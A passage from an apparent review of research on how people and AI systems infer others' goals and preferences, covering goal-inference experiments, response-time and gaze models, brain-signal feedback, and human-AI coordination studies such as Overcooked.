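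Despite these criticisms, accurate predictors can help researchers look for mechanisms. Peterson and colleagues used their unconstrained network to find what existing theories were missing, then wrote a simpler theory that included it. Ho and Griffiths describe a similar method that Agrawal and colleagues applied to more than 10 million judgements about which pedestrians a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid a collision. The team compared an interpretable model with a neural network and added features to the interpretable model wherever the network predicted better, until the two were about equally accurate. This identified features that people respond to, but did not establish which of them ought to matter.

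Chat assistants without training like Centaur's also predict people whenever they guess what a user would choose. One worry is that these assistants expect people to be more rational than people are, but the available evidence bears on this only indirectly. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education and income of participants in lottery experiments and asked them to predict the participants' choices. Both models predicted more caution than the participants showed, though o1-mini was closer. Both did worse in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. Someone who consistently avoids risk can still satisfy expected utility theory, so predicting too much caution is not the same as predicting too much rationality.

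Other studies tested how language models choose for themselves. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o, DeepSeek v2.5 and several others were less prone than people to most of the decision biases tested. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that o4-mini and a DeepSeek model chose between gambles much more consistently than people did, although all the language models distorted probabilities more than people did. A model that predicted people's choices from its own would often overestimate their consistency. These results don't show whether language models do predict people that way, and all the models tested are much older than the assistants people use in late 2026.

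### The smoker who wants to quit

Evans and colleagues imagine a smoker who wants to quit. Suppose this smoker lights a cigarette on 95% of their breaks at work. One model assumes that the smoker likes smoking and has no wish to stop, and it predicts a cigarette with probability 0.95. Another model correctly assumes that the smoker wants to quit but gives in to cravings. It slightly underestimates the cravings, so it predicts a cigarette with probability 0.90.

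The average log loss is about 0.199 for the first model and 0.215 for the second (lower is better). A developer who selects models by accuracy will therefore choose the first, which is wrong about what the smoker wants. If the developer corrects the second model's estimate of the cravings, the two models tie. The scores don't measure whether a model accounts for the smoker's wish to quit. But an assistant based on the first model might order more cigarettes before the packet runs out, while one based on the second might offer help with quitting.

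A wider range of decisions would help to separate the models. The smoker might pay for a course on quitting, buy small packets at a higher price per cigarette, or take breaks with colleagues who don't smoke. The first model wouldn't predict any of this. Generality is more useful than accuracy for finding out what someone wants, provided the rival explanations predict different decisions in the new situations. Even then, the decisions don't prove what the person wants. Someone who enjoys smoking might take the course to please their family, and an observer would have to assume something about the person to decide between the two explanations.

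Ho and Griffiths hope that resource rationality will generalize across tasks. It can explain, for example, why people pay extra attention to extreme outcomes. Doing so makes an estimate from a few imagined samples less variable, but also biases it. In principle, an observer who knew how much time and effort thinking takes could predict a person's strategy in a task that nobody had studied. The recorded decisions hardly test this. Jacob and colleagues used the same framework for mazes, conversation and chess, but they fitted it separately to each task and did not check whether a person who thinks little in one also thinks little in another.

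How much this matters to a developer depends on what the prediction is for. A self-driving car can use the copying program to predict whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road, since that program was the most accurate at the crossing. An assistant designed to help the same pedestrian has to recognize that they are trying to reach the other side, even while they stand still.

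## Experiments on how people infer each other's goals

Anyone watching that pedestrian stand still would guess that they want to cross. People make such guesses all day, so psychologists can study the model of other people behind them. An experimenter shows volunteers a person's behaviour on a screen, asks what the person wants, and compares the answers with those of several programs, each of which assumes a different way of planning. The comparison tests a theory of how observers think about the person on the screen, not whether that person plans that way, and people may well think of each other as more rational than they are.

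### Moving figures in a maze

Baker and colleagues asked 16 volunteers to watch videos of "aliens", small circles that moved across a grid towards one of three lettered goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 videos paused before the alien arrived, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

A second group of 16 saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. A third group, of 23, saw an alien take up to four routes to the same place, then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

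Three programs did the same tasks. All assumed noisy rationality, so that an alien usually took the shortest path to its goal, but they allowed different kinds of goal. A fourth program simply assumed that the alien wanted whatever it had just moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each program's answers and the volunteers' average answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| What the program allows | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
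|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A stop on the way to the goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Simple rule (last move only) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

A near-rational planner matched people's judgements almost perfectly in every task, as long as it had the right kind of goal. The simple rule came close in the first two tasks because most of the aliens walked fairly directly to one goal, so any sensible observer would name that goal.

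The videos with a gap in the wall distinguish better between the explanations. When an alien walked round the end of the wall instead of through the gap, and its latest move suited goals A and B equally well, the volunteers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien that wanted B would have saved time by using the gap. The simple rule ignores the detour, so it rates the two goals about equally. People evidently consider the routes someone could have taken but didn't.

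In the third task, a long enough list of stops could explain any path. The volunteers inferred a stop only when they had good evidence for it, such as a long detour or several routes from different starting points that all passed through the same place. The program behaved similarly because it gave more complicated goals a lower starting probability. A preference for simplicity works here, despite Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the program holds the planner fixed.

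People seem to expect others to act more erratically in some settings than in others. The β that best fitted the volunteers' answers was 2 in the first task, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Before the second task, the experimenters said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go, which may have led the volunteers to expect more erratic behavior.

These experiments are the main evidence that a near-rational model of others works well, and research on children supports them. Infants between 6 and 12 months old expect a moving shape to keep taking the most efficient path to its goal when its surroundings change. Ho and Griffiths describe a proposal that common-sense psychology is a "naïve utility calculus", in which people assume that others maximise utility.

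But nothing in the maze videos required a model other than a near-rational one. The aliens faced no temptations and never got stuck, and the programs assumed that the aliens knew the whole maze. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to navigate almost optimally. If so, a near-rational model would be right for mazes but might be wrong elsewhere.

The close match also leaves open how observers reach their answers, because Baker's models fit two accounts. Observers may hold a theory that others act rationally, or they may imagine themselves in the alien's place and use their own planning. The difference matters to anyone who wants to write a program with the same skill, because a person's own planning already has human limits, which a program has to learn.

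### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues also showed volunteers Alice's walk, which ended at the donut shop, and Beth's detour to the café, to see whether people's explanations would match the model's.

In the first experiment, 120 volunteers in two groups saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the person had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to temptation for both walks, judging that Alice had given in to it and Beth had avoided it. They gave lower ratings to a wish for variety, a liking for long walks and a simple preference for donuts.

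The second experiment removed most of these hints. The volunteers knew nothing about the person's tastes or knowledge, and they wrote explanations in their own words, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. Explanations based on false beliefs and ordinary preferences now outranked those based on temptation, as they did in the model. One volunteer wrote that the person had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. Few explanations fell outside the categories the model could represent.

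In the third experiment, 50 volunteers saw the three lunches described earlier, two at the donut shop and one at the café after a detour. Evans and colleagues report that 54% of the volunteers (27 people) inferred a preference for the café, compared with the model's probability of 59%. An even split is within the reported margin of error of 7 percentage points, and the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives a wider margin of about 14 points. Someone who only counted visits would have inferred a preference for the donut shop, so either many of the volunteers took the routes into account or many were guessing.

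Together, the experiments suggest that people readily understand temptation as an explanation for someone's walk, but it isn't their first explanation when ignorance or taste would also account for it.

### Mistaken plans

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied tasks in which a bad plan can irreversibly ruin the attempt, which rarely happens on a walk to lunch. They used the gem mazes and lettered blocks from the simulations of limited planning, and analysed the answers of 18 volunteers for the mazes and 27 for the blocks. Each task had 16 animations, which paused at intervals so that the volunteers could choose the goal or goals they thought most likely.

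Their model starts with the planner that searches only a few steps ahead, then adds two other kinds of mistake. The person sometimes does something other than what they planned, like dropping a block in the wrong place. When spelling with blocks, they may also aim for a misspelled word for a while.

In one maze, a figure wastes its key on the first of two doors to the red gem, much like the person who got stuck in the earlier simulations. The volunteers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that it would never get there. The model made the same inference, while noisy rationality shifted towards the yellow gem, which the figure could reach without a key. In one of the block animations, someone spells "paer". The volunteers and the model inferred "pear", while noisy rationality favoured words like "reap", which takes fewer moves to make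 from "paer" than "pear" does.

The model's answers across all the animations correlated with the volunteers' average answers at 0.87 for the mazes and 0.86 for the blocks, higher than any alternative model's. Noisy rationality did slightly better for mazes in which the figure merely took a few false steps. It also did surprisingly well for short-sighted plans with the blocks, probably because correcting them took only one or two moves.

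How much an observer needs to know about human planning therefore depends on the size of the mistake. When someone steps out of the house and turns straight back for their keys, an observer can call it a slip with little loss of accuracy. But if the person walks all the way to the bus stop before turning back, the observer needs some idea of how people forget to plan ahead.

Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's settings to agree as closely as possible with these same volunteers, though their own model also did better than its rivals under most other settings. No model had the same best settings in both tasks. The best β for noisy rationality was 0.125 in the mazes and 2 with the blocks, and the limited planner needed much noisier search in the mazes than with the blocks.

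People can apparently allow for a mistake without being able to describe it. When asked whether a mistake had occurred, 81% of volunteers noticed one in the mazes and 70% with the blocks. Nobody reported a mistake when there was none. But volunteers correctly identified slips of action only 20% of the time. A developer might therefore learn more by asking human observers what someone was trying to do than by asking them what went wrong.

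### What another person has noticed

The figures in the gem mazes could see every door, but the person in Rane and colleagues' bakery example hadn't noticed the shortcuts through unlocked buildings. In that study, 100 volunteers watched this person and three others walk through the same three grids. For each person, the volunteers answered two true-or-false questions, one about whether the person knew about the shortcuts and one about which destination the person preferred.

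| Person on the screen | Volunteers who inferred the right preference |
|---|---|
| Knows the shortcuts, prefers the bakery | 99% |
| Doesn't know them, prefers the bakery | 70% |
| Knows the shortcuts, prefers fast food | 98% |
| Doesn't know them, prefers fast food | 98% |

The second person, from the earlier example, is the difficult case. The program that inferred preferences and awareness together correlated with the volunteers' answers at 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the program that inferred only preferences.

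Each of those correlations is based on only four points. The program that scored 0.76 was confidently wrong about the second person, so a program can get a respectable correlation just by getting the easy cases right. That is a reason to examine the difficult cases separately, as in the studies of gaps in walls and wasted keys.

The instructions helped the volunteers a lot by explaining that the shortcuts were hard to see, that some people might not be paying attention to them, and that everyone would go to their favourite place if they thought they could reach it. The experiment shows that people can use a model of limited attention when somebody gives them one, but not that they would think of it unprompted, for example when a neighbour doesn't know about financial support and so doesn't apply for it.

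### Inferring how someone thinks

*People Reconstruct Others' Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems* points out that models of social reasoning usually cover only states such as knowledge and preferences, whereas people also infer that someone is reasoning, distracted or trying to remember. It proposes that observers represent another mind as a system that carries out computations, and use Bayesian reasoning to infer which ones. Across six experiments, this theory matched people's graded judgements about, for example, what someone was thinking about. Of the work described here, this is the most direct evidence that ordinary observers use something like a process model.

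People's bodies also limit how they carry out a plan. In a preregistered experiment in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), volunteers saw someone make one move with building blocks and judged which of two structures that person was trying to build. The predictions of a model that accounts for how people handle objects correlated with their answers at 0.88, significantly better than any alternative. In a second experiment, volunteers saw only the blocks before and after, and judged whether the builder had used one hand or two. The model also closely matched these judgments.

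Observers can learn what is normal for a person, so they don't always need a detailed theory of that person's limits. *Beyond rationality* reports that people quickly learn an individual's odd way of moving and discount it when they interpret that person's actions. Whether they saw a purpose in an extra movement depended on how efficient that individual usually was, not on the shortest possible path.

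Expectations about ability also affect how people judge actions. Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues in which people rewarded a learning program for its moves. People gave a moderately good move a high reward when the program was a beginner, but a low or even negative one when it had already learned the best path. They judged the move against what the program should have been able to do, so an AI that treated their rewards as the value of the move itself would misunderstand them.

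### Human judgement as a standard

In nearly all these experiments, the figures on the screen had no real goals. Baker and colleagues drew the aliens' paths themselves. Where a study has a correct answer, as with the gems and the bakery, that answer is the goal the experimenters gave a figure when they designed its behaviour. A program that agrees with the volunteers reproduces how people interpret such figures, but it could still be wrong about a real Alice, who might have gone into the donut shop to meet a friend.

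Some procedures also make observers look more unanimous than they are. Alanqary and colleagues paid volunteers according to how much probability they gave the intended goal, and excluded those who scored very low. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) asked 46 people to read about a player on an obstacle course and rate which trophy the player was after. They excluded six for disagreeing with the majority on at least five of seven scenarios. Researchers have to remove people who click at random, but a rule like this would also remove someone who thought carefully and reached an unusual interpretation.

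A more serious worry is that observers may make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority of 25 observers will be right about 98% of the time. If their mistakes are identical, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, however many observers there are.

Shared errors seem to occur. Quillien and Taylor Davies (2026) modelled observers with different amounts of mental capacity. Those with more capacity represented what another person believed, including false beliefs. Those with less tracked only what the person knew, and they went wrong in the same situations as young children, other primates and adults under mental strain. Consistent with this, *Adults Represent Others' Logical Inferences Even When It Is Unnecessary* (2025) found that adults track conclusions that someone else could draw, but the effect disappears when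 the task is demanding.

Observers can also read too much into behavior. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people who watched artificial learners readily described them as having knowledge and weighing their options, which the paper treats as anthropomorphic. A simple learning program may do neither, even if every observer thinks it does.

An AI that learned to interpret people by copying observers would also make such errors. Evans and colleagues name alternatives to human judgement as a priority for future work.

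The defence is that normative assumptions have to come from somewhere other than behaviour, and the judgements that people share are an obvious source. In intuitive physics, many people expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving, and an experiment can show them that they are wrong. But no recording of someone eating cake can show that they hate cake and always choose the worst option. If everyone dismisses that explanation, a defender can say that their agreement is part of what makes it a bad one.

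People also seem to be good at this kind of judgement. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that we can predict what strangers want even in situations they have never faced. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He argues that such predictions work because people want many things as a means to other things they want. Someone who wants to stay healthy and knows about scorpions won't want one nearby. An AI could use the same structure to infer many unknown wants from a few known ones.

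This is an argument, not an experiment, and it is most convincing for desires that almost everyone has. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it is harmless. Observers might agree about what this person is trying to do and still disagree about whether to help.

Human judgement is more useful for ruling out absurd explanations than for choosing between sensible ones. Nearly everyone could tell what the people in Rane's easy cases preferred, but the volunteers split almost evenly over the three lunches. Agreement within one group also does not show that an explanation is right, since Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour differently.

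Researchers could measure part of the shared error by giving real people goals, recording what they do, and asking others to infer those goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recorded five people acting out assigned goals, but used the recordings to test a program. Researchers could show the same recordings to human observers and count how often a confident majority is wrong. The method would work less well for studying temptation, because there are no real donuts to tempt a volunteer who has agreed to walk to a café on a screen.

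## Response times, eye movements and brain recordings

When someone chooses between two cafés, researchers can record how long they hesitate, where they look and how their brain activity changes. Decision times and eye movements are evidence about the steps a person goes through, at Marr's algorithmic level, while brain recordings measure the implementational level. These data help an AI infer goals only if they differ between people who make the same choices but want different things.

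### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often analyse decision times with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 to explain performance in memory tasks. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* lists later uses, including research on ageing and on how alcohol affects people's ability to detect movement.

The model describes a choice between two options, A and B. The person keeps a running tally of evidence, which starts at zero. Evidence for A pushes the tally up and evidence for B pushes it down, with random jitter at every moment. The person chooses A when the tally reaches a threshold at a, and B when it reaches −a. The drift, v, is the average rate at which the tally moves towards A. If the jitter has a variance of 1 per second, then

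P(choose A) = 1/(1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.

To apply the model to preferences, researchers assume that v is the difference in value between the options. The first formula is then noisy rationality with β = 2a. A cautious person sets a high threshold, waits for more evidence and therefore chooses more consistently. In 2018 Fudenberg and colleagues derived a version of the model from a person who learns about the options while deciding but, other things equal, would rather decide sooner. This version is therefore related to the resource-rational models.

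| | Drift (v) | Threshold (a) | Chooses A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| Tom | 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 3.70 s |
| Ann, on a quiet morning | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 s |

If drift measures strength of preference, Ann's preference is twice as strong as Tom's. Tom still chooses A as often as Ann does, because he makes up for weaker evidence by waiting for more of it. An observer who saw only how often they choose A would infer equally strong preferences, and would need their response times to see the difference.

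On a quiet morning Ann raises her threshold. Like the airport driver with time to think, she becomes more consistent without wanting A any more than before. Her choices alone would double the observer's estimate of her preference. With the times as well, the observer can solve the two formulas for v:

v² = ½ × (mean choice / mean time) × ln(odds of choosing A).

The mean choice is the proportion of A choices minus the proportion of B choices. It is 0.5 for Ann on both kinds of morning and 0.25 for Tom.

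The comparison between Ann and Tom assumes that their evidence is equally noisy. If Tom's jitter had twice the standard deviation, a drift of 0.5 and thresholds at 4 and −4 would produce the same choices and times, and his drift would equal Ann's. Timing also doesn't show which option a person prefers. The mean time is the same for v and −v, so an anti-rational person, whose tally drifts towards the option they like less, would decide just as quickly. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because response times only make the record of behaviour more detailed. They can help measure how strong a preference is once the observer has assumed that people tend to choose what they like.

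### Learning preferences from response times

Response times are most useful when someone nearly always makes the same choice. With a threshold of 1, a person chooses A 98.2% of the time if the drift is 2 and 99.8% of the time if it is 3. Fifty choices would contain about one B on average in the first case and almost none in the second, so the choices alone would hardly be enough to tell the two drifts apart. But the mean response time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33 seconds.

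*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves a general version of this for rewards that are a weighted sum of an option's features. As the rewards get larger, the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially, while the error of the paper's estimate, which also uses response times, grows much more slowly. The paper's experiments support the result, but the drift-diffusion model generated their response times, including those for a large collection of computer-generated images.

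*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a simpler calculation, dividing the mean choice by the mean time to get v/a. This ratio is enough to rank one person's options if their threshold stays the same, but it is a poor way to compare people. Ann's usual ratio is 0.5 and Tom's is 0.125, so her preference would look four times as strong as his when it is only twice as strong.

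The researchers tested the method on a program that had limited time to find a person's favourite option by asking them to choose between pairs. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to data from participants in three earlier experiments, then used it to simulate those participants' answers. The program made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. In separate simulations, response times added little when preferences were weak.

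The gains from response times are smaller with real choices. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) analyses an experiment in which 100 people repeatedly chose between a smaller sum immediately and $10 later. It fits a model to each person's first 100 choices and predicts the remaining 40 or so. The model was wrong about 7.5% of the time when it used only choices and 6.3% when it also used response times, which is about one fewer mistake in every 80 predictions.

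Including response times also changed the model's estimates of what people want. For almost 90% of participants, the estimated discount factor was higher, so they appeared more patient. Echenique and colleagues consider these estimates more credible because the model predicted better with response times. But as the smoker example showed, better predictions don't guarantee a better account of what someone wants, especially when the improvement is this small.

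Response times may help more when an AI has seen only a few of a person's choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a small language model on food choices from an experiment with 42 people, then tested it on people it had not seen. Given four example choices from a person, it predicted their other choices with 58.1% accuracy without response times and 60.5% with them. Given sixteen, its accuracy was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them.

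Sun and colleagues go further and argue that an AI cannot adapt correctly to new people from choices alone. But their proof concerns a simplified network that must infer preferences using a fixed linear rule. In their own model of choice, standard logistic regression could recover the same preferences from enough varied choices. Response times therefore make learning faster for a single person whose β is known, but they aren't required.

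### Pooling answers from many people

Developers who train chat assistants usually combine judgements from many annotators, which creates a different problem. Suppose 70 people mildly prefer answer A, with a drift of 0.5, and 30 strongly prefer answer B, with a drift of −2. If everyone has a threshold of 1, A will win about 52% of the votes, even though the average drift of −0.25 favours B. A single reward function fitted to the votes would slightly favour A.

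Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if each anonymous person answers only once. Their method gives quick answers more weight than slow ones. They tested it on the same choices between money now and money later, treating the answers as anonymous. On a scale where 1 means the estimated preferences point in exactly the right direction, their method scored 0.998, compared with about 0.993 for choices alone.

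The method that used only choices was already close to the right answer, which the researchers had calculated from each participant's own choices. The test therefore shows that response times can partly make up for not knowing who gave which answer, but not that they reveal wants that a person's choices would miss.

The proof also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, but Ann's and Tom's differ. If annotators differ in caution, the method could give hasty people more influence than careful ones. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge this and discuss possible adjustments.

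*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's judgements from fastest to slowest and trains the reward function to treat the faster ones as stronger. This avoids comparing one person's speed with another's. With simulated response times, the method matched a choice-only method while using 61–83% as much data.

When Kaufmann and colleagues applied the method to real response times, from 227 crowdworkers judging language-model answers, the times were not a useful measure of preference strength. They suggest this was because annotators also had to rate the answers in several categories and justify their ratings. Agreement between annotators was more useful. When the researchers ranked judgements by how many of four annotators agreed, the reward function's score on a separate benchmark rose by 3 percentage points. This test is the most relevant to chat assistants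 because it used real annotators and the kind of text that developers train on.

### What else makes people fast or slow

A quick decision may mean a strong preference, but it may also mean that the person hardly thought about it. If the half-awake person who takes the first drink in view ends up with tea on three mornings in four, always in about 0.3 seconds, the formula for v gives about 0.96. The observer would conclude that this person prefers tea nearly twice as strongly as Ann prefers A, although the choices contain no information about the person's preference.

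Psychologists have made the opposite mistake by treating quick choices as intuitive without allowing for strength of preference. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) re-examined two sets of choices. After accounting for how strongly people preferred one option, the researchers found no evidence that either type of choice was systematically faster. They could also create or remove an apparent difference in speed by changing which options they offered. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* adds that the faster of two responses may still be slow enough for careful thought.

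How much a response time reveals about a decision also depends on the circumstances. In experiments on social choices, *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* found that people decided faster when the options differed more in value, even under time pressure. The relationship was much weaker when people had to wait ten seconds before answering. Many had probably made up their minds earlier, so the recorded time no longer measured how long the decision took. Response times are unreliable for the same reason when a chat user steps away before picking an answer.

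Long answers also make response times harder to interpret. *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* describes the drift-diffusion model as designed for choices that take less than about 1.5 seconds on average. An annotator may need minutes to read two essays, and that time depends on the text as well as on the preference. Researchers can subtract a fixed time for viewing the options when people choose between pictures of snacks, but they can correct for reading time less easily when every pair of texts has a different length.

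Decision speed can still be useful evidence, and people seem to use it themselves. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* reports that observers can work out something about others' preferences without seeing what they chose. But an AI that does the same needs to know what else affected the person's speed.

### Eye movements

In the standard drift-diffusion model, the drift is the same wherever a person looks. In 2010 Krajbich, Armel and Rangel proposed an attentional version, in which the drift depends on which option the person is looking at. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan recount that later work extended the attentional model to purchases and to choices among more than two options.

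In a simple form of the model, an option counts for only part of its value while the person isn't looking at it. Suppose that part is half, and tea and coffee are both worth 3. The drift is then 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 towards whichever drink the person is looking at. If they look at the tea 70% of the time, the average drift is 0.6 towards tea. With a threshold of 1, they will choose tea roughly three times in four.

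An observer who had only the choices and response times would infer a preference for tea. If the observer also had the gaze data and knew how much gaze affects the drift, they could infer that the person likes the drinks equally. An assistant could then buy whichever drink was cheaper.

Gaze can also show which options a person considered. If the peanut shopper never looked at the cheaper packet, their leaving it on the shelf is no evidence that they dislike it. Inferring that they considered a packet because they looked at it is less reliable, since someone can look at a packet without taking in its price.

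People may look longer at things they already like. An AI that attributed the extra looking to chance would then discount part of a real preference. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by controlling how long each option is visible, but an assistant watching an ordinary shopper cannot.

Proposals to learn preferences from gaze are less developed than those for response times. The food experiment that Sun and colleagues used included eye tracking, but their program used only the choices and response times. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* suggests a more modest use of gaze, in which future systems would detect when people aren't paying attention and discard their answers.

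### Value signals in the brain

Brain recordings might avoid these problems if they could measure the tally or the values directly. Ho and Griffiths cite studies that seemed to find brain areas accumulating evidence, but also note work that disputes this. People's choices and response times can fit the drift-diffusion model even if no part of the brain keeps such a tally.

De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of research in which motivation is best explained by the brain calculating expected value on a common scale. A brain signal on that scale might help predict choices, but it would need to do better than cheaper methods. In many food-choice experiments, participants first rate each item, so a useful signal would have to improve on predictions made from those ratings alone.

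Even a signal that predicted every choice would not be a reward function. De Font-Reaulx distinguishes the reward of an outcome, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, which includes everything the person expects to follow from it. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the difference o makes to other things she values.

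Suppose Miriam finds the injection slightly unpleasant, so r = −1, but it lowers her chance of flu from 10% to 4%. If having the flu is worth −50 to her, the protection is worth 0.06 × 50 = 3, and the vaccination has a total value of 2. When she thinks about the injection, a signal that tracked value would be positive, while one that tracked reward would be negative. An AI that mistook the value signal for a reward signal might offer her more injections than she needs.

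Someone therefore has to establish what a signal represents before an AI can use it. This is the same problem as labelling the parts of a known algorithm, except that researchers have a scanner instead of the program's code. They can compare the signal with choices, ratings or reports, but these are the same kinds of evidence that the brain recording was supposed to improve on. If Miriam's choices are mistaken, a signal matched to them will reproduce the mistake.

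### Brain signals as feedback for AI

Some researchers already use brain signals to train AI systems. Most of this work uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. When a person notices an error, EEG can detect a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) describes earlier studies in which people only had to watch while these responses served as feedback for programs playing maze games, controlling simulated bodies and operating simulated robots.

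*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) points out that EEG signals are brief and easily disturbed. It explores functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures changes in blood flow in the brain, as an additional source of feedback. The evidence for fNIRS is at an earlier stage. Results in *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) suggest that fNIRS signals can be mapped to how well a program is performing, which the paper presents as a first step towards training an AI with them. A signal that tracks a program's performance at a known task is still far from one that shows what a person wants when nobody has specified the task.

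In a maze game, the experimenters know the goal and can check whether an error signal follows a real error. Outside the laboratory, the signal may mean only that something surprised the person. Suppose a robot guides someone to the bakery by a shortcut through an unlocked building, and the person doesn't know about the shortcut. Their brain may produce an error signal even though the robot is taking the best route. A robot that learned to avoid such signals might take the person to the fast-food restaurant instead. To find out whether the person objected to the route or misunderstood it, somebody would have to tell them about the shortcut and see whether the signal went away.

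## Tests of assistants and reward models with people

A user can judge a robot guide by whether they reach the bakery sooner, whatever model of people the robot uses. A crude model may be good enough by this standard if the user can easily correct its mistakes. Even an accurate model may be useless if it leads the robot to help at the wrong moment. Researchers have applied this standard to partners in a cooking game and to assistants that infer goals. They have also applied it, less directly, to the reward functions that developers use to train chat assistants.

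### A partner in the kitchen

In a competitive game such as Go, an opponent's mistake can only help a program that expects perfect play. When the program and its partner share a goal, the partner's mistake hurts them both, and it does more damage if the program expected the partner to play perfectly. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and try to serve as many soups as they can, for 20 points each. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and put it in a dish.

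At the time, developers often trained game-playing programs by self-play, in which a program practises with copies of itself. Carroll and colleagues compared a self-play program with two others, one that practised in a small population of different programs and one that practised with a model of a human player. To build the model, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a neural network on half of the recordings to predict a person's next action. They trained a second network on the other half to stand in for people in simulated tests.

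The self-play program scored very well with copies of itself and far worse with the stand-in. In one kitchen it had learned to use only one of the two pots, so it waited there while its partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen it moved as if its partner would walk in one direction, and it kept bumping into anyone who came the other way. The program trained with the human model used both pots and often adapted to its partner's route.

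Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one of the three programs. The program trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the other programs' habits, which the stand-in could not do. These results exclude 41 games in which the data were incomplete or the players seemed more interested in testing the program than in cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), but the advantage over the population-trained program remained.

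The human model copied actions without representing goals or steps of thought, so the study is evidence that some information about people is better than none, but not that an assistant needs a process model. The study also shows that a program can rely too heavily on a human model. In simulated tests, a planning program did well when it had an exact model of the program standing in for the person. When it had the slightly different model trained on the other recordings, and both players always took their most likely action, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

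The human model may have helped simply because it behaved less predictably than a copy of the program. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but later work suggests that varied practice can help a lot. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent trained on many different conventions, or ways of sharing the work. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people played with four agents, including this one. They beat the average score for playing with an expert human only when they played with this agent.

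Practice partners need to differ in what they want as well as in how they play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of the game with onions and tomatoes, in which a person who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes. An agent that had practised only with partners who played for the highest score added onions anyway, making a mixed soup that nobody had ordered. The proposed remedy is to include practice partners with other tastes, even tastes that lower the score. The agent was wrong about what its partner wanted, so a better account of how people plan would not have prevented the mistake.

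### Literal and pedagogic people

People who know that a robot is learning from them may try to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call such people pedagogic and those who only pursue their goal literal. In their example, someone shows a robot whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is not allowed, both take the pavement.

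Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes that the person is literal, then

P(grass is fine) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

If the robot assumes that the person is pedagogic, its probability that the grass is fine falls to 0, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were fine. If the person is actually literal and the grass is fine, this more sophisticated assumption makes the robot certain of something false. The opposite mistake is milder, because a robot that assumes a teacher is literal is only less sure than it could be.

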